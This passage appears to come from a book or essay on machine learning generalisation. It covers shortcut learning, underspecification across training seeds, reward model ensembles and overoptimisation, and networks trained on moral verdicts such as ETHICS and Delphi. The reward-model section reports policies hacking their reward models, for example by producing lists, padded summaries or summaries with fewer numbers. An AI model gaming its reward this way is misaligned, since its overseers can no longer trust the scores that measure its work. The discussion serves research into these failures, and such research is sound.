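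If the spurious rule is less accurate, so that D_spurious is larger than D_robust, we can rearrange this as

N > (L_robust − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_robust).

This is the crossover point. Suppose the robust rule takes 3,000 more bits to state than the shortcut and predicts every label perfectly. The table shows how the crossover depends on how many extra bits the shortcut needs to encode each label. For the other columns, we assume that the shortcut errs equally often in both directions and that its probabilities match its error rate.

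| Excess bits per label | How often the shortcut is wrong | Cases needed | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 1 case in 47 | 20,000 | about 430 |
| 0.01 | about 1 case in 1,160 | 300,000 | about 260 |
| 0 | never | no finite number | none |

The number of cases needed rises fifteenfold from the first row to the second, but the number of exceptions falls. A rare exception takes more bits to encode than a common one because the shortcut gave it a lower probability. The total excess is roughly the number of bits needed to list the exceptions, so a learner gives up the shortcut when the list becomes longer than the better rule. This suggests that a few hundred deliberately collected exceptions could have the same effect as a very large number of ordinary cases.

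In the last row, the two features agree in every example, so the shorter rule is still preferred whatever N is. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' claim that shortcuts rarely disappear just because a dataset grows. More data helps only if some of it contradicts the shortcut.

The formula may also explain the puzzling experiment with the imperfect simple feature. A rule based on that feature has an excess of 0.1 bits per label, because it has to guess in a tenth of the cases. The crossover is then ten times the difference in length. A training set could therefore be large enough to teach the complex features on their own, but too small to justify their extra length when the simple feature is available. Below the crossover, the two-part code is shorter if it uses the simple feature and memorises the leftover cases. Shah and colleagues did not measure lengths in bits, so this explanation remains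 a conjecture.

### Testing the formula with coloured digits

To use the formula, one has to measure L(p) for a neural network. Marty and colleagues do this with prequential coding, in which a learner predicts each label after training on all the earlier ones. At first it predicts badly and pays many bits per label, and then the cost falls towards a stable level. The length of the final rule is the total paid above that level:

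L(p_N) ≈ Σ [log2(1/p_i(y_i | x_i)) − log2(1/p_N(y_i | x_i))],

where p_i is the network trained on the first i − 1 cases. If a learner's cost falls steadily from 1 bit per label to zero over 1,000 cases, for example, the rule has a length of about 500 bits. A simple rule, by this measure, is one that the learner can pick up from few cases. Retraining after every case would take too long, so the researchers retrained only at increasingly widely spaced points.

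Sterkenburg's objection applies here, since every learner prefers rules that are short in its own code. But the theory still makes a testable prediction. Marty and colleagues measured the length of each rule separately, on data with every other feature shuffled. They then predicted which rule a network would learn when all the features were available.

The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the shortcut experiment, the digits were coloured red or green. In three quarters of the images, one colour was used for high digits and the other for low digits, and in the remaining quarter the colours were swapped. The digit's shape was always reliable. Colour was easy to learn but predicted the label correctly only 75 per cent of the time, which gives it an excess of about 0.81 bits per label.

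Marty and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on datasets of many sizes. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature in the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. With few training images the networks relied on colour, and with more they relied on shape. The change came at about the dataset size the theory predicted, but it was gradual instead of sudden as predicted. The researchers suggest that networks near the crossover use a mixture of both features, which their calculation doesn't allow for. When colour was made less reliable, the networks switched to shape with fewer training images, as the formula implies.

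### When more data leads to a worse rule

The same calculation can also favor a less robust rule. The right feature is not always the best predictor of the recorded labels, because labels can contain noise and data often come from several sources with different patterns. Marty and colleagues call these sources environments. A network that can identify a case's environment may predict its label better than the robust rule does, but it will then fail in an environment that was not in its training data.

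Such a rule is usually long, because the network has to learn the marks of each environment as well as what follows from them. If L_env and D_env are its length and its excess cost, it overtakes the robust rule when

N > (L_env − L_robust) / (D_robust − D_env).

For example, suppose a rule that relies on the wrong feature takes 40,000 bits more to describe than the robust rule but saves 0.05 bits per label. The learner switches to it at 800,000 cases. Below that number, simplicity bias favors the robust rule because the other rule's extra accuracy saves fewer bits than its extra length adds. The first row of the table puts the lower limit at 20,000 cases, so the learner uses the right feature between 20,000 and 800,000 cases. Above that range, collecting more data from the same sources makes the learned rule less reliable elsewhere.

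There may be no amount of data at which a learner that minimises the total prefers the robust rule. Suppose the shortcut is the one in the second row, which the robust rule overtakes only at 300,000 cases, and the environment-dependent rule saves 0.2 bits per label instead of 0.05. The environment-dependent rule then overtakes the robust rule at 200,000 cases, and the learner switches directly from the shortcut to the environment-dependent rule at about 205,000 cases.

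To test this regime, Marty and colleagues changed the digit task in three ways. They reversed 15 per cent of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 85 per cent of the time. They used two environments of equal size that paired colours with labels in opposite ways, so colour alone did not predict the label. They also added a watermark to the last column of pixels in each image, using one of 50 random patterns of 32 black or white pixels assigned to that image's environment. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could use the watermark to identify the environment and combine this with the colour to predict every label, including the reversed ones.

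Shape has an excess of about 0.61 bits per label in this task, so the networks have a lot to gain from using the watermarks. But they relied mostly on shape at intermediate amounts of data, and turned from shape to the watermarks only with larger datasets. The theory predicts that larger sets of patterns delay this change, because there is more to memorise, and that noisier labels bring it forward. Across the variations of both experiments, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.976.

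That is strong support for the theory in a very favourable setting. The networks were small, the images were simple, and each rule used features that the others ignored. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually involve several partly predictive features that interact, in which case there may be no single dominant feature to switch from. The method also requires researchers to know in advance which feature is right, so engineers who don't yet know that can't use it to decide when to stop collecting data.

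Something similar to the watermark result has happened in medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, recognising the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well.

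Earlier training complicates both regimes. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned much of the structure that a complex rule needs, which makes the robust rule easier to learn and moves the first crossover to a smaller dataset. But the same argument applies to the environment-dependent rule. If a model can already recognise where a text came from, it has almost nothing left to learn for that part of the rule, so simplicity bias offers less protection against learning the rule.

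### The two regimes in a moral example

In a hypothetical case, engineers collect accounts of how people treated one another, along with verdicts from users of two web forums. Most of the wrong acts involve violence, and their descriptions mention it. As in the earlier example, the rule "wrong if the description mentions violence" is much shorter for the network than a rule about harm and consent.

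Suppose the rule based on harm and consent takes 3,000 more bits to describe than the violence rule, which fails in about 1 account in 47. With 5,000 accounts, the network learns to look for violent words and misjudges cases like those of the surgeon and the nephew. Past 20,000 accounts, it has seen more than 400 such cases, and harm and consent explain the data in fewer total bits. If the engineers had discarded such cases as atypical, adding more accounts would never have had this effect.

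The forums also disagree about some acts. Most users of one forum condemn reading a partner's messages, while most users of the other excuse it, so a rule based only on the act can't predict both sets of verdicts. But each forum has its own slang, abbreviations and ways of telling a story, and a network trained on enough accounts can learn to recognise them. It then predicts the verdict that each forum's own users would give, which raises its score on held-out accounts from both forums.

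A hospital's ethics committee now asks the network about a nurse who read a patient's messages. The request is written in neither forum's style, so the verdict depends on which style it is closer to. Trained on less data, the network would have kept relying on harm and consent and had a better chance of judging the case on its merits.

This last rule is not a divergent extension as defined earlier, because the recorded verdicts conflict and no single human rule matches all of them. It is a mistake if the engineers wanted to know whether the nurse did something wrong, but it may not be if they wanted to predict what each community would say.

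## Do equally accurate networks agree on unfamiliar cases?

Suppose the engineers in the last example train a second network on the same forum verdicts, with the same design and method. Only the random numbers that set its starting parameters and shuffle the accounts are different. These are all determined by a single number called the seed, which engineers usually pick arbitrarily. The new network scores as well as the old one on held-out accounts from both forums, but it may still give the ethics committee a different answer about the nurse.

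D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score alike on held-out data and behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, grows as

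dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I,

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. If that is 0.25 per day, an illness with β = 1.25 and D = 1 fits the counts, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 10. But at the peak of the epidemic, the one-day illness affects about 2 per cent of the population and the ten-day illness about 36 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

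### Shared shortcuts and variation between runs

Underspecification differs from shortcut learning. If violent words predict the recorded verdicts better than harm and consent do, any network that learns the data well will rely on violent words, whatever its seed. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the rule we want is not the best predictor of the training labels. Underspecification requires rules that predict the labels about equally well, and we detect it as variation between training runs. The two problems overlap, since runs that differ only in their seed can learn different shortcuts.

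Runs can also agree when the data fit more than one rule. For example, every network trained on the images that joined digits to photographs relied on the digit. If training draws roughly from the distribution P(f | S) described earlier, we should expect this when one rule has nearly all the probability. A shortcut that training returns 99 per cent of the time will appear in all of five runs about 95 per cent of the time. If training returns it half the time, it will appear in all five only about 3 per cent of the time. So agreement between runs is evidence that the learner's bias is strong, but not that the rule is right. Variation is most likely when neither rule has much of an advantage, for instance near the crossover point in the previous section.

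D'Amour and colleagues looked for variation by retraining networks with new random seeds and giving them stress tests, which use cases chosen to reveal what a network relies on. Fifty copies of a standard image network averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of these networks disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Part of that increase is expected, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones. But accuracy on the unusual photographs also varied more between networks than it would have if the errors had been random.

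Another of their tests is closer to moral judgement. They fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, a language model from Google, to rate how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether each network rated a sentence about a doctor as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and did the same for other professions. For each network, they calculated the correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks, while their correlation with human similarity ratings on the standard test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. An engineer who looked only at the standard test would have had little reason to prefer the networks that relied less on stereotypes.

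### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied this kind of variation in more detail by fine-tuning BERT 100 times on a large collection of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

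Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. On average, two networks gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs.

The researchers then used a test designed to catch networks that rely on crude rules. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the networks' accuracy on pairs where this rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

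| Type of sentence pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The range for swapped subjects and objects is much too wide for a few hard examples to explain. Some networks almost always applied the crude rule, while others usually avoided it. This matters for moral judgement because "the guard hit the prisoner" and "the prisoner hit the guard" contain the same words but may deserve different verdicts.

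The row for passives shows a shortcut that the networks shared in the same experiment. None of them reliably recognised that "the student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "the student stopped the doctor". The 100 networks disagreed widely about swapped subjects but hardly at all about passives, which nearly all of them got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training could equally well reach, so a network's starting weights and the order of the examples determine where it ends up. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes their finding that the networks that handled word order well and those that used the crude rule lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low error, and moving between separate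 basins means passing through settings with higher error.

Picking the run with the best held-out score is unlikely to solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment that fine-tuned BERT's smaller version 1,000 times on a different language task. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 if the test cases were unlimited, so most of the apparent differences came from the particular cases in the test set. The top 15 per cent of runs on one held-out set were just 0.09 points better than average on another. For BERT's larger version, the estimated standard deviation was 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were better than others. But a run that scores better on familiar cases may not behave better on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between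 their image networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs and on corrupted ones.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

A reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses, and engineers usually build one in order to train another model with its scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether equally accurate reward models agree. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁ is

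P = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)])).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The researchers trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed determined the starting parameters and which sample of a large text collection the model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The first task used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and the second used human preferences between replies from an assistant. The third used labels for whether one text supports another, to score summaries for factual accuracy.

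Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries, 69.2 per cent on assistant replies and 91.3 per cent on factual support, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.8 points.

The reward models agreed much less when they had to pick the best of several new responses. In this test, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and each reward model selects the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models selected the same Reddit summary.

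| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

These percentages may exaggerate the problem, since a choice between two excellent summaries hardly matters. The scores are better evidence. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above the average summary. Reward models with the same pretraining seed scored it 1.96 points above average, and those with different pretraining seeds scored it 1.68 points above. The first model's choice was therefore partly due to its own errors, and models with the same pretraining seed shared more of those errors. The gap between the two groups persisted in larger models.

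This suggests that much of a reward model's behavior on unfamiliar responses comes from pretraining, before it is trained on any human preferences. Two companies could collect identical comparisons, fine-tune different language models on them, and end up with reward models that make different predictions about what people want.

### What happens when a policy is optimised against one of them

The language model that engineers train with a reward model's scores is called the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues used the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a policy π to maximise

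average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the original policy π₀, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lowering λ lets the policy change more to achieve a high score.

As training went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's outputs. They agreed least when λ was low and they came from different pretraining runs. To judge whether the outputs were improving, the researchers used a much larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The table gives the larger model's scores for assistant replies when the policy was trained against the smallest reward models. Each ensemble averages the scores of five reward models.

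| λ | One reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining seed | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With one reward model, quality rises as the penalty weakens from 0.3 to 0.1, then collapses as it weakens further. Eventually the policy produces replies that its reward model scores highly but the judge scores badly, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

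Suppose 64 replies are equally good, and a reward model scores each one as its true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring reply then has an error of about 2.3 on average, so choosing it only picks out one of the model's largest overestimates. Reinforcement learning goes further by training the policy to write such replies more often.

### Why ensembles reduce the problem without removing it

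Averaging helps to the extent that the members make different errors. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and a fraction ρ of this variance comes from errors that all k members share. The average then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

If five members share no errors, the error of the top reply in the example falls from 2.3 to about 1.0. If they share half of the error variance, it falls only to 1.8, and adding more members could not bring it below about 1.7. Using different pretraining seeds helps because it lowers ρ. In a test with the largest reward models, a single model or an ensemble chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and the judge compared that choice with an ordinary summary. The judge preferred the chosen summary 85.3 per cent of the time for single models, 87.3 per cent for ensembles with a common pretraining seed, and 90.0 per cent for ensembles with different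 seeds.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that the ensembles had not removed. In the human preference data for assistant replies, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the replies were lists for three of the five policies trained against a single reward model, and for the policy trained against all five models together. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for factual errors. According to the researchers, ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but are overconfident far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

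Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tried cautious ways of combining the scores of five reward models, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty that grows with the variance between the scores. Neither method showed any overoptimisation when choosing among up to 12,500 responses, even with a quarter of the training labels reversed. In reinforcement learning, avoiding overoptimisation also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy, which had to be 20 times larger with a single reward model.

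The results probably differ partly because the studies used different standards to judge answers. Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human raters, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. If that model and the five smaller ones all overrated long answers, this would not have counted as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and examined the outputs directly, so they could more easily notice such a bias. Their automatic judge has a similar weakness, because it was trained on the same data as the reward models. They found more reward hacking when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on those data.

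Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, conclude from earlier studies that ensembles improve robustness but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit. They did not test ensembles themselves. They improved reward models' performance on held-out comparisons by adding four explicit inputs, including response length. This may well help on familiar responses, but Eisenstein's policies exploited length, among other features, so a better held-out score does not show that the reward model is safer to optimise against.

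### Training hypotheses to disagree

Members of an ordinary ensemble learn different rules only by chance, and a strong simplicity bias makes this unlikely. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed DivDis, which trains a network to learn different rules. It needs labelled training cases and unlabelled cases from the unfamiliar population. The network has two or more output layers, called heads, each representing a separate hypothesis. Training rewards every head for matching the labels on familiar cases, and each pair of heads for giving statistically independent answers on the unlabelled ones.

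Training heads to give independent answers works better than training them to give opposite ones. Suppose one head uses violent words to decide whether an act is wrong, and the unlabelled cases contain equal numbers of all four combinations of violent or peaceful wording and harmful or harmless acts. A second head that always gives the opposite answer disagrees on every case but still relies on the wording. If the second head instead relies on whether the act is harmful, it disagrees on only half the cases, and its answers are independent of the first head's. DivDis measures dependence by mutual information, which is 1 bit for the opposite heads and 0 for the independent ones.

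To choose between the heads, DivDis ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the heads' predictions differ, has people label the top-ranked cases, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If one head relies on violent words and the other on harm and consent, a label for the surgeon's operation would show which is right. Labelling another account of an ordinary assault wouldn't help, because both heads already classify it as wrong.

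Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. An ordinary ensemble of two networks had 34.8 per cent accuracy on its worst group of test images, and using labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0 per cent. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent. With four labels from the unfamiliar population, it did better than two other methods with 128, including the last-layer retraining described in the previous section. It also scored over 75 per cent on the images that joined digits to photographs, where existing methods did no better than guessing.

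The advantage is smaller when the training data already contain some exceptions to the shortcut. On one such dataset, of celebrity photographs, DivDis reached 55.0 per cent accuracy in the worst group. A rival method reached 81.1 per cent when it used labels identifying the groups to tune its settings, but 40.6 per cent without them.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) take a related approach. They train several networks so that, for each training case, the direction of small input change that most affects one network's answer is at right angles to the corresponding direction for each of the others. With high-dimensional inputs, networks can meet this condition by differing only in how they react to meaningless changes that never occur in natural images, so a further term in the training objective keeps the directions close to changes that do occur.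 On questions about photographs, the method produced networks that usually gave identical answers while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues emphasise that choosing among these networks requires outside information, such as labels for unfamiliar cases or an expert's knowledge of the task.

### What the extra labels can settle

A label can be used to choose between two hypotheses only if people agree on what the label should be. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of responses. Annotators' preferences diverged on more than 30 per cent of the pairs, mostly because of differences in taste or unclear prompts, not mistakes. Standard reward models predicted a clear winner for these pairs, much as they did when annotators agreed. Reward models trained to predict a distribution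 of scores were better at identifying which pairs divided people. People may often disagree about the same moral cases on which the hypotheses differ, and a single label would then favour the hypothesis that matches one annotator's view.

DivDis also depends on its unlabelled cases. If every violent act in that collection were wrong and every peaceful one permissible, the two heads could not become independent by using different features. Engineers who worry about a rule like wrong* would need descriptions of later kinds of act. They can't collect these, but they can invent some, such as a story about someone selling a copy of a friend's memories, on which the two heads' answers could differ.

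Errors that all the hypotheses share are harder to find. If every head classifies the same harmful act as acceptable, the measured disagreement is zero, and the method never selects that case for human labeling. Disagreement among McCoy's 100 networks would have flagged very few passive sentences for a human to check, even though the networks got nearly all of those sentences wrong. D'Amour and colleagues also point out that retraining with new seeds does not explore every predictor that fits the data.

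Labelling a random sample of the unfamiliar cases can expose some of the errors that all the heads share. Lee and colleagues found this a much less efficient way to choose between heads, because many of the labels go to cases on which the heads already agree. But shared errors are found among those cases. If all the heads are wrong about 1 per cent of the cases, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those errors. Labelling more cases won't reveal an error that only affects a kind of act nobody thought to include in the collection.

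## What have networks trained on moral judgements learned?

When a network trained on moral verdicts makes mistakes, their pattern is a clue to the cause. A network that relies on a shortcut should make mistakes wherever the shortcut's feature is misleading, while one that has learned a grue-like exception should make them only where the exception's condition holds. Mistakes due to noise should follow no pattern and should change with the random seed. A network can also copy people's judgements so closely that it reproduces their inconsistencies.

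The evidence comes from networks trained specifically on moral labels and from general language models, which learn mostly from ordinary text and are asked for moral verdicts afterwards.

### Killing and letting die

The philosopher Marcello Guarini has trained small networks on moral cases since the mid-2000s. The version of his Moral Case Classifier that he described in 2013 judges cases in which one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die, with motives and consequences from a list of 14. The network reads a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the activity of its 24 hidden units into a memory so that it can combine the next phrase with the earlier ones. Guarini trained it on 59 cases to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one, then tested it on 267 others.

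Some of the cases imitate Judith Jarvis Thomson's story about a person who wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. Guarini labelled it permissible to let another person die to escape an imposed burden, but not to kill for the same purpose. The training set had four cases of each type, and the test set had 33 of each. The network's classifications matched Guarini's labels in all 66 test cases.

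A very simple rule, with no special clause for violinists, can produce this pattern. Suppose that killing counts −3 towards permissibility, allowing to die counts −1, and escaping an imposed burden counts +2. Killing to escape the burden then scores −1 and is impermissible, while letting someone die to escape it scores +1 and is permissible. Guarini calls considerations like these contributory standards. Each always counts in the same direction, although in his version its weight can vary between cases. In a related paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he is interested in "surveyable" standards, meaning ones limited in length and complexity, which is close to asking for a short description.

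He had several reasons to think the network had learned something like this. It classified the bare case "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although he had never trained it directly on that case. Among the hidden units, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case one way along the main axis of variation, and self-defence or the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. When he replaced the act with an input the network had never seen, so that Jill did something meaningless to Jack and escaped an imposed burden as a result, the network classified the case as permissible.

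This last test resembles a test for wrong*. A network that reversed its verdicts for unfamiliar acts should have counted Jill's escape from a burden against her, but this one seems to have counted it in her favour. This is only one case, though, and there is no human verdict on a meaningless act to compare it with.

One of Guarini's results suggests that a network can give correct verdicts even when its hidden units rank moral considerations differently. In the space of hidden units, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, allowing for how spread out each group was, although the network's output was "impermissible". Guarini infers that the burden outweighs the killing in the first set of weights, and that the final weights reverse this. An engineer who kept the hidden units and trained a new last layer on other verdicts might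 therefore get a different rule about such cases.

The classifier supports the view that a network can find a short, humanlike rule from a few dozen verdicts. But it is a poor test of whether networks learn shortcuts, because Guarini chose the phrases and nearly all of them describe something that matters morally, so the network had no tone or slang to rely on.

### The two tests in ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in ordinary English about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In the everyday morality part, the network reads a first-person account and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they describe. Paid online workers wrote about 10,000 short accounts, and about 11,000 longer ones came from a Reddit forum where users vote on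 whether the writer was in the wrong.

How the researchers built the dataset affects which shortcuts it allows. For the short accounts, they asked for pairs of similar scenarios with opposite verdicts, which makes tone and topic less useful as shortcuts. But they also wanted clear cases, so they kept a short account only if at least four out of five additional workers agreed about it, and a Reddit post only if 95 per cent of the votes did. The dataset labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, assuming nothing unusual is happening. A network that labels every break-in as wrong classifies this example correctly, and it may never be given an example, such as a firefighter breaking in, that shows the rule is too crude.

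The dataset has two tests. To build the harder one, the researchers trained two small networks, compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on four fifths of the examples and had them predict the rest. They repeated this with different splits until they had predictions for every example, then put the examples with the largest prediction errors in the harder test. The table shows accuracy on everyday morality, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

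| Model | Trained on the labels? | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | yes | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| BERT-base | yes | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| BERT-large | yes | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | yes | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | yes | 85.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3 | no, only a few examples in its prompt | 73.3% | 66.0% |

Part of the drop probably occurs because the networks relied on a shortcut that fails on the hard test. Word averaging ignores word order, so it can use only the general character of the vocabulary. It did better than guessing on the ordinary test but worse than guessing on the hard one, so the vocabulary in the hard cases tends to suggest the opposite of the recorded verdict.

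However, a filter that selects examples models get wrong also tends to select mislabelled ones. The hard test contains about 18 per cent of the everyday examples. If 4 per cent of all the labels were wrong and all of those examples ended up in the hard test, they would make up 22 per cent of it, and a perfect judge would score only 78 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an additional round of label checking for the ordinary test but not for the hard one. *Ethic-BERT* (2025) is therefore probably too generous when it describes the hard test as ensuring that models rely on "deeper moral reasoning rather than statistical shortcuts". A low score could be due to shortcuts or wrong labels, and we can't tell from the score alone how much is due to each.

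The choice of filter also complicates comparisons between models. BERT-base lost 38 points and GPT-3 lost only 7. GPT-3 may have relied less on features peculiar to this collection, since it had barely been trained on it, or the filter may have selected examples that BERT's close relatives get wrong.

These scores are now out of date. More recently, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave 400 one-sentence ETHICS scenarios to 14 openly available language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, without training them on the labels. They scored each scenario by how much more probability the model gave to words such as "acceptable" than to words such as "wrong". In a random pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable scenario, the acceptable one gets the higher score about 90 per cent of the time for a typical model, and at least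 73 per cent of the time for every model. This measure differs from accuracy, and ETHICS has been public since 2020, so some of the models' training text may have included its scenarios. Still, fairly small general models can now separate most clear cases without special training.

### What single mistakes can show

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe individual errors, which are more useful than the totals for understanding the causes. BERT-base gave a 55 per cent probability that it was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". Changing the name to "Ruth" lowered the probability to 46 per cent, which reversed the verdict. With "her" in place of a name, the probability was 37 per cent for "advised" and 63 per cent for "commanded".

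I think "wrong unless her name is Ruth" is more likely to be noise than a gruesome exception, because the network's output was close to the threshold and a small nudge from any word was enough to tip it. Swapping the two names in several hundred other scenarios would help to settle this. If "Ruth" lowered the probability nearly every time, the network would have a systematic rule about a name, and if the changes went in both directions it would not. The verb is different, because commanding someone really is worse than advising her. The network's mistake there is to accept the advice, which was already bad enough to be wrong.

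In the dataset's well-being part, a network learns to score how pleasant a situation is by comparing pairs of situations. RoBERTa-large scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at 11.5. People don't prefer smaller prizes, so the network can't have learned this ordering from them. It also scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7. This gap, however, plausibly comes from a human inconsistency, since people use the two phrases to express different moods.

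It is hard to judge how stable these errors are. Hendrycks and colleagues report each model's best result across all their runs, so the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. The reward models described earlier also disagreed a good deal, even though they were almost equally accurate.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained an existing 11-billion-parameter language model on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, which they compiled from five datasets, including ETHICS. The resulting model, Delphi, gave the recorded judgement on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples from this collection, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. A journal version of the study followed in 2025.

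Some of Delphi's answers are hard to explain by crude shortcuts. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. "Save" and "please" are both pleasant words, so a rule based on tone would have trouble separating the last two. It also labelled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. But Jiang and colleagues chose these examples to show what the system could do, and they acknowledge that it was prone to biases and inconsistencies. After they put it online, users soon found and posted its mistakes, and the team updated it to prevent racist and sexist judgements.

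Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, 2022) tried to find out what general principles Delphi had learned. They could query it only through its website, so they adapted questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views.

Fraser and colleagues first had to deal with a problem of wording. Delphi agreed with every statement in one of the questionnaires and with every rephrasing, and it disagreed with almost all the direct negations. A person who accepted every statement would answer the same way, but so would a network that had learned to agree with general statements unless they contain a word like "not". Delphi also almost always agreed with statements such as "Sometimes I am proud of my country", which people usually take to mean "sometimes but not always". Fraser and colleagues worked around this by counting how often Delphi rejected milder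 denials, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history". Delphi's handling of negation looks like a shortcut, although their test wasn't designed to prove that.

On the questionnaires, Delphi gave the most weight to individual autonomy, care and fairness, and the least to loyalty. It agreed with every item about treating all people's welfare as equally important, and with none of the items about harming someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues had expected its principles to resemble those of young, English-speaking North Americans, who probably supplied many of the labels, and they mostly did. So Delphi seems to have learned the outlook of a particular group.

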